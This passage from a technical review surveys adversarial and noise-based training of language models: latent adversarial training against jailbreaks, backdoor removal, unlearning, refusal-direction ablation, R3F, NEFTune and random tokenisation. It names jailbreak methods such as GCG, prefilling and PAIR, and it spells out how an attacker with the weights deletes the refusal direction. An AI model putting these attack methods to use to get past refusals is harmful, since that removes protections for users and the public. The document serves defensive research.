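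Write $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities with the perturbation in place. To train against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, the search minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(r \mid x) - \log\left(1 - P_\delta(c \mid x)\right).$$

The weight update then minimises the same expression with the completions swapped,

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(c \mid x) - \log\left(1 - P_\delta(r \mid x)\right),$$

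plus a loss on the benign data, computed without any perturbation. For Llama 2, the benign loss was ordinary cross-entropy on good answers. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which generally preserved abilities better.

The attack on refusals has an untargeted part, although the method is called targeted. The first term of $L_{\text{attack}}$ makes the harmful completion more likely, and the second makes the refusal less likely. The attack perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attack and the defence use different completions. It perturbs the residual stream at four layers, each with its own $L_2$ budget.

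The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the embeddings and the later layers.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
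| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient search over tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (gradient search for a suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Training with the perturbations lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2, an earlier defence that searches for adversarial text during training, took more than 6,000 times as much. On Llama 2, targeted latent training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

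It is less clear how much the latent perturbations contribute. On Llama 2, embedding perturbations alone cut the success rate of prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little to improve. The measured success rates also depend on the automatic grader. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, although the comparison between methods changed little. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, including one that disguised a harmful request as a question about history.

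They also trained Llama 3 with untargeted perturbations, which only pushed the model away from refusing. This harmed general performance less than the targeted version did. The resulting model was similarly or slightly less robust to most attacks, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG. Both attacks try to get the model to begin a compliant answer, which is close to what the targeted search does in training. The targeted version's advantage may therefore come partly from training and testing on similar attacks, as happened with random targets on ImageNet.

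The targeted method helped most clearly against backdoors (also called trojans). Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared and fine-tuned them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored how harmless the answers were. When the training prompts included imperfect guesses at the keywords, answers to prompts with the real keyword scored an average of −5.0 after DPO alone and 2.6 after DPO with latent perturbations. The perturbations still helped greatly without any guesses, although for one keyword they raised the score only from −4.3 to zero. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one point, but they fell by 2.3 points in one of the runs with guessed keywords.

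This is consistent with the entrenched trojans that Casper and colleagues saw. Their trojans produced nonsense strings, and their method used no information about the response. Sheshadri and colleagues knew that the backdoors led to harmful answers, so they could aim their perturbations at eliciting harmful text without knowing the trigger.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, so the search only has to find perturbations that make the model reproduce the text it should forget. Sheshadri and colleagues applied this to potentially dangerous biology. An unlearning method based on gradient ascent cut a model's score on a biology test from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations cut it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But retraining on just two examples, up to 20 times, brought the first model back to 63.0% and the second to 55.4%. Across all their biology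 and cybersecurity tests, retraining recovered 75% of the lost score when unlearning didn't use latent perturbations and 60% when it did.

These experiments show that adding a targeted search helps, but none of them includes random latent perturbations, so they don't show how much of the benefit random noise could provide.

### What latent training does to refusal

Earlier research found that chat models represent refusal mostly along one direction in the residual stream. An attacker with access to the weights can estimate this direction and remove it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether latent adversarial training makes refusal harder to remove. They compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with versions trained on untargeted perturbations of the embeddings or the fourth layer.

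The attack subtracts the average activation on 100 harmless requests from the average on 100 harmful ones and scales the difference to a unit vector $\hat{r}$. It then replaces every activation $h$ with $h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h$, which deletes the component along $\hat{r}$. Under this attack, the embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the latent-trained model. The embedding-trained model was clearly the most resistant, but the difference between the other two is within sampling error for 520 requests, so the result does not show that latent training made the model easier to attack.

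The internal change was larger. The researchers used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which activations on harmful and harmless requests differ. The top two accounted for about 74% of the variance after latent training, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. Latent training made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected the perturbations to spread it over more directions. The direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking all three models.

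Abbas and colleagues call the perturbations noise, but they come from a gradient search. Without a model trained on random perturbations for comparison, it is unclear whether the concentration results from the search or from perturbing that layer at all.

### Replacing SMART's search with noise

Other researchers perturb embeddings to improve ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset can make it overfit or lose useful general features, and a penalty on unstable predictions may prevent this. SMART, a method from 2019, adds the VAT penalty in a symmetric form:

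$$L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \left( D[p(x), p(x+\delta)] + D[p(x+\delta), p(x)] \right),$$

where $x$ now stands for the embeddings. FreeLB, also from 2019, instead searches with several gradient steps on the true-label loss.

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3F, which keeps SMART's penalty but replaces the search for an adversarial perturbation with a single random draw from either normal or uniform noise. Random perturbation training made the same change to VAT on images. With normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, R3F's average penalty for small $\sigma$ is $\lambda\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the matrix from VAT. A variant, R4F, also limits how sharply the final classification layer can respond to changes in its input.

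If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, an ordinary training step takes as long as three forward passes. An R3F step takes as long as four. A SMART or FreeLB step takes as long as $3 + 3S$ forward passes, where $S$ is the number of search steps, so at least six.

R3F needs less computation than the adversarial methods FreeLB and SMART, and was about as accurate. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, R3F scored 71.2, compared with 71.1 for FreeLB, 70.6 for SMART and 68.0 for standard fine-tuning. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the four scores ranged only from 96.4% to 97.0%. The R3F scores are the best of ten runs, while those for the adversarial methods are published figures. The median R3F run on SST-2 scored 96.2%, slightly below standard fine-tuning, so the noise did not help on every task.

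R3F's low compute requirements also made it practical to use on summarisation. It raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from 39.3 to 40.5 on news headlines and from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts. These gains show that noise can help, but there were no SMART or FreeLB runs on these tasks to show whether an adversarial search would have helped more.

On images, VAT clearly beat random perturbations. The gap may be smaller here because the models are pretrained, which leaves less for any regulariser to improve. Noise size may also matter. R3F's noise has a fixed size per coordinate, so its total length grows with the text, while the image experiments fixed the total length. Later work has sometimes treated the ranking as settled. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) leaves SMART and FreeLB out of its comparison on the grounds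 that R3F had already outperformed them.

### NEFTune

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, simplified the idea further by dropping the divergence penalty. They add noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, and train it on the correct answers as usual. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers in each embedding, the noise is

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\, u, \qquad u_i \text{ uniform in } [-1, 1].$$

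Each $u_i$ has variance $1/3$, so the noise added to a whole text has a Euclidean norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, regardless of the text's length. With $\alpha = 5$ and a 100-token text in Llama 2 7B, no embedding entry changes by more than 0.008. The method needs no extra passes through the model.

Jain and colleagues measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons won by Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on each of four datasets.

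| Fine-tuning data | Without noise | With NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

NEFTune's widely quoted gain of 35 points is for Alpaca, where the baseline was weak. The gain on the other three datasets was 8 to 9 points. Scores on four standard multiple-choice tests did not change, so NEFTune seems to affect how a model answers more than its knowledge.

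Part of the gain may come from length, because models trained with NEFTune write longer answers and Jain and colleagues found a strong correlation between length and AlpacaEval scores. They argue that length alone cannot explain the improvement and that the noise reduces overfitting. The noise-trained model had a higher loss on its own training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and its answers copied less wording from the training set. These results are consistent with regularisation, but the small drop in loss on new data seems a weak explanation for a 35-point gain.

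The improvement also shrank with QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by storing the model at low precision and training a small number of added weights. On Alpaca, the best noise level raised the 7B model from 26.7% to 31.4% and a 30B model from 41.1% to 43.1%. ChatGPT graded these tests, so the gains are not directly comparable with those graded by GPT-4.

*Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), which adapts language models to clinical text, also found that $\alpha = 5$ worked best among the values it tested. However, its formula puts $\alpha$ inside the square root, which would make the noise less than half as large as in NEFTune at that setting, so this result only weakly supports the original value.

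The NEFTune experiments do not compare its noise with adversarial perturbations or test robustness to attack. Jain and colleagues caution that further training an already aligned chat model might weaken its ability to avoid toxic answers.

### Adversarial perturbations and noise with little data

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) directly compare NEFTune with gradient perturbations in *Small Data, Big Noise*. Their basic method, SDBN, takes one FGSM step on the embeddings using the true label. They combine it with fine-tuning methods that train few weights, such as LoRA, which learns a small correction to each weight matrix.

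The adversarial step helped most when data were scarce. With 5% of the training data from Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 categories, it raised the accuracy of a BERT model with LoRA from 36.3% to 43.3%. With all of the training data, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 91.8%. The step made training on each batch take 40% longer.

Under word-level errors such as deleted or swapped words, SDBN beat both plain fine-tuning and NEFTune on Banking77. Results on other tasks were more mixed. In the table, BLESS is a task about relations between words, while SQuAD and TweetQA are question-answering tasks. A dash means the comparison did not include the method.

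| Test | Plain | NEFTune | SDBN | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS, clean | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | – | – |
| BLESS, one character deleted | 60.7 | 61.2 | 60.8 | – | – |
| SQuAD, DeBERTa, clean | 55.0 | 55.0 | 57.8 | – | – |
| SQuAD, Llama 3.2 1B, clean | 58.9 | 59.7 | – | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3.2 1B, words swapped | 32.4 | 32.7 | – | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| TweetQA, Llama 2 7B, clean | 68.1 | 69.3 | – | 76.6 | 66.7 |
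| TweetQA, Llama 2 7B, characters deleted | 51.6 | 55.1 | – | 60.6 | 49.5 |

Neither noise nor adversarial search did better in every test. NEFTune did better than FreeLB and SMART on SQuAD with Llama, while FreeLB did much better than NEFTune on TweetQA. The Llama models were trained on only 200 examples, so a different choice of examples could change the ranking.

NEFTune is also not a matched control for SDBN. For a 20-token sentence in BERT, SDBN's step of 0.0001 per coordinate has a length of about 0.012, while NEFTune's noise at $\alpha = 5$ has a length of about 2.9. If the gradient were equally large in every coordinate, NEFTune's noise would typically change the loss about twice as much as SDBN's step, but it would lower the loss as often as it raised it. Comparing the two methods therefore tests two practical recipes but gives little evidence about the effect of direction alone.

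Deleting a character can split a familiar token into several rare ones, which moves the embeddings much further than either method does in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore tried a variant, SDBN-h, that uses real typos instead. It lists single-character edits of the sentence and uses the gradient to pick the one likely to raise the loss most. SDBN-h reached 65.1% on BLESS with a character deleted, about four points above NEFTune and the basic method.

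For text generation, GPT-5.2 wrote several altered versions of each training example, and the model was trained on the version with the highest loss. This scored 59.8 on clean SQuAD with Llama 3.2 1B, about the same as NEFTune, but 80.8 on TweetQA, higher than FreeLB. The altered versions include typos like those in the tests. A control trained on a randomly chosen version would show whether choosing the highest-loss version matters or whether the extra variety is enough.

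Cohen and colleagues also found that accuracy on Banking77 was 57.6% when they perturbed the embeddings, but only 6% to 7% when they perturbed hidden layer 1, 5 or 10. They conclude that perturbations deep in the network destroy meaning in ways that no real sentence could. But Casper and colleagues got good results from perturbing hidden layers, varying the perturbation budget for each method. The low accuracy may be due to the size of the perturbations, because even at the embeddings, raising SDBN's step size from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced accuracy on Banking77 from 72.9% to 4.4%.

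### Random changes to the tokens

Another option is to change the tokens themselves at random. The same string usually has many possible tokenisations. A model might read "revolution" as one token, although its vocabulary also allows "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Models normally train on one standard split, which an attacker can exploit by choosing a different split of the same text.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words, using random splits of the text into tokens. After standard fine-tuning, accuracy was 94.0% with standard tokens, 29.8 points lower with random splits, and only 6.1% with the most damaging splits found by a search. Fine-tuning on splits sampled uniformly from the possible ones kept accuracy at 69.6% under the same search, without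 lowering accuracy on standard tokens.

Training on random splits protected the model against a search far more than random noise protects image classifiers. This may be partly because standard fine-tuning leaves the model unfamiliar with unusual splits of any kind, so training on random ones removes a general weakness. An image classifier, by contrast, already copes well with faint random noise and fails only in particular directions. The task may also exaggerate the benefit, because splitting a word into smaller tokens makes its letters easier to identify. The attack is a greedy search that changes the split a little at a time, so a stronger one might do more damage. Steger and colleagues did not compare random splits with training on adversarially chosen ones.

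Random tokenisation helped less without weight updates. Randomly tokenising ten solved examples in an eight-billion-parameter model's prompt raised its accuracy on randomly tokenised questions about letters from 72.3% to 80.7%, but the gains on general question-answering tasks were small.

Random changes can also regularise pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. Without augmentation, its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes through the data, then rose as the model overfitted. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and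 delayed it until pass 28.

The type and amount of noise both mattered. Hiding 15% of the tokens behind a special mask gave a minimum of 3.910, and random replacement was less effective at 5% or 30% than at 15%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a wrong token is harder than a mask because the model has to work out from context that something is wrong. The best combination lowered the minimum to 3.805 by using 5% random replacement, reversing half of the training sequences and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead.

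These gains are for ordinary text, and the experiments include no adversarial training or attacks. Average accuracy on five standard tasks rose from 41.0% to 42.5% with random replacement alone, although scores on individual tasks are noisy for such a small model.
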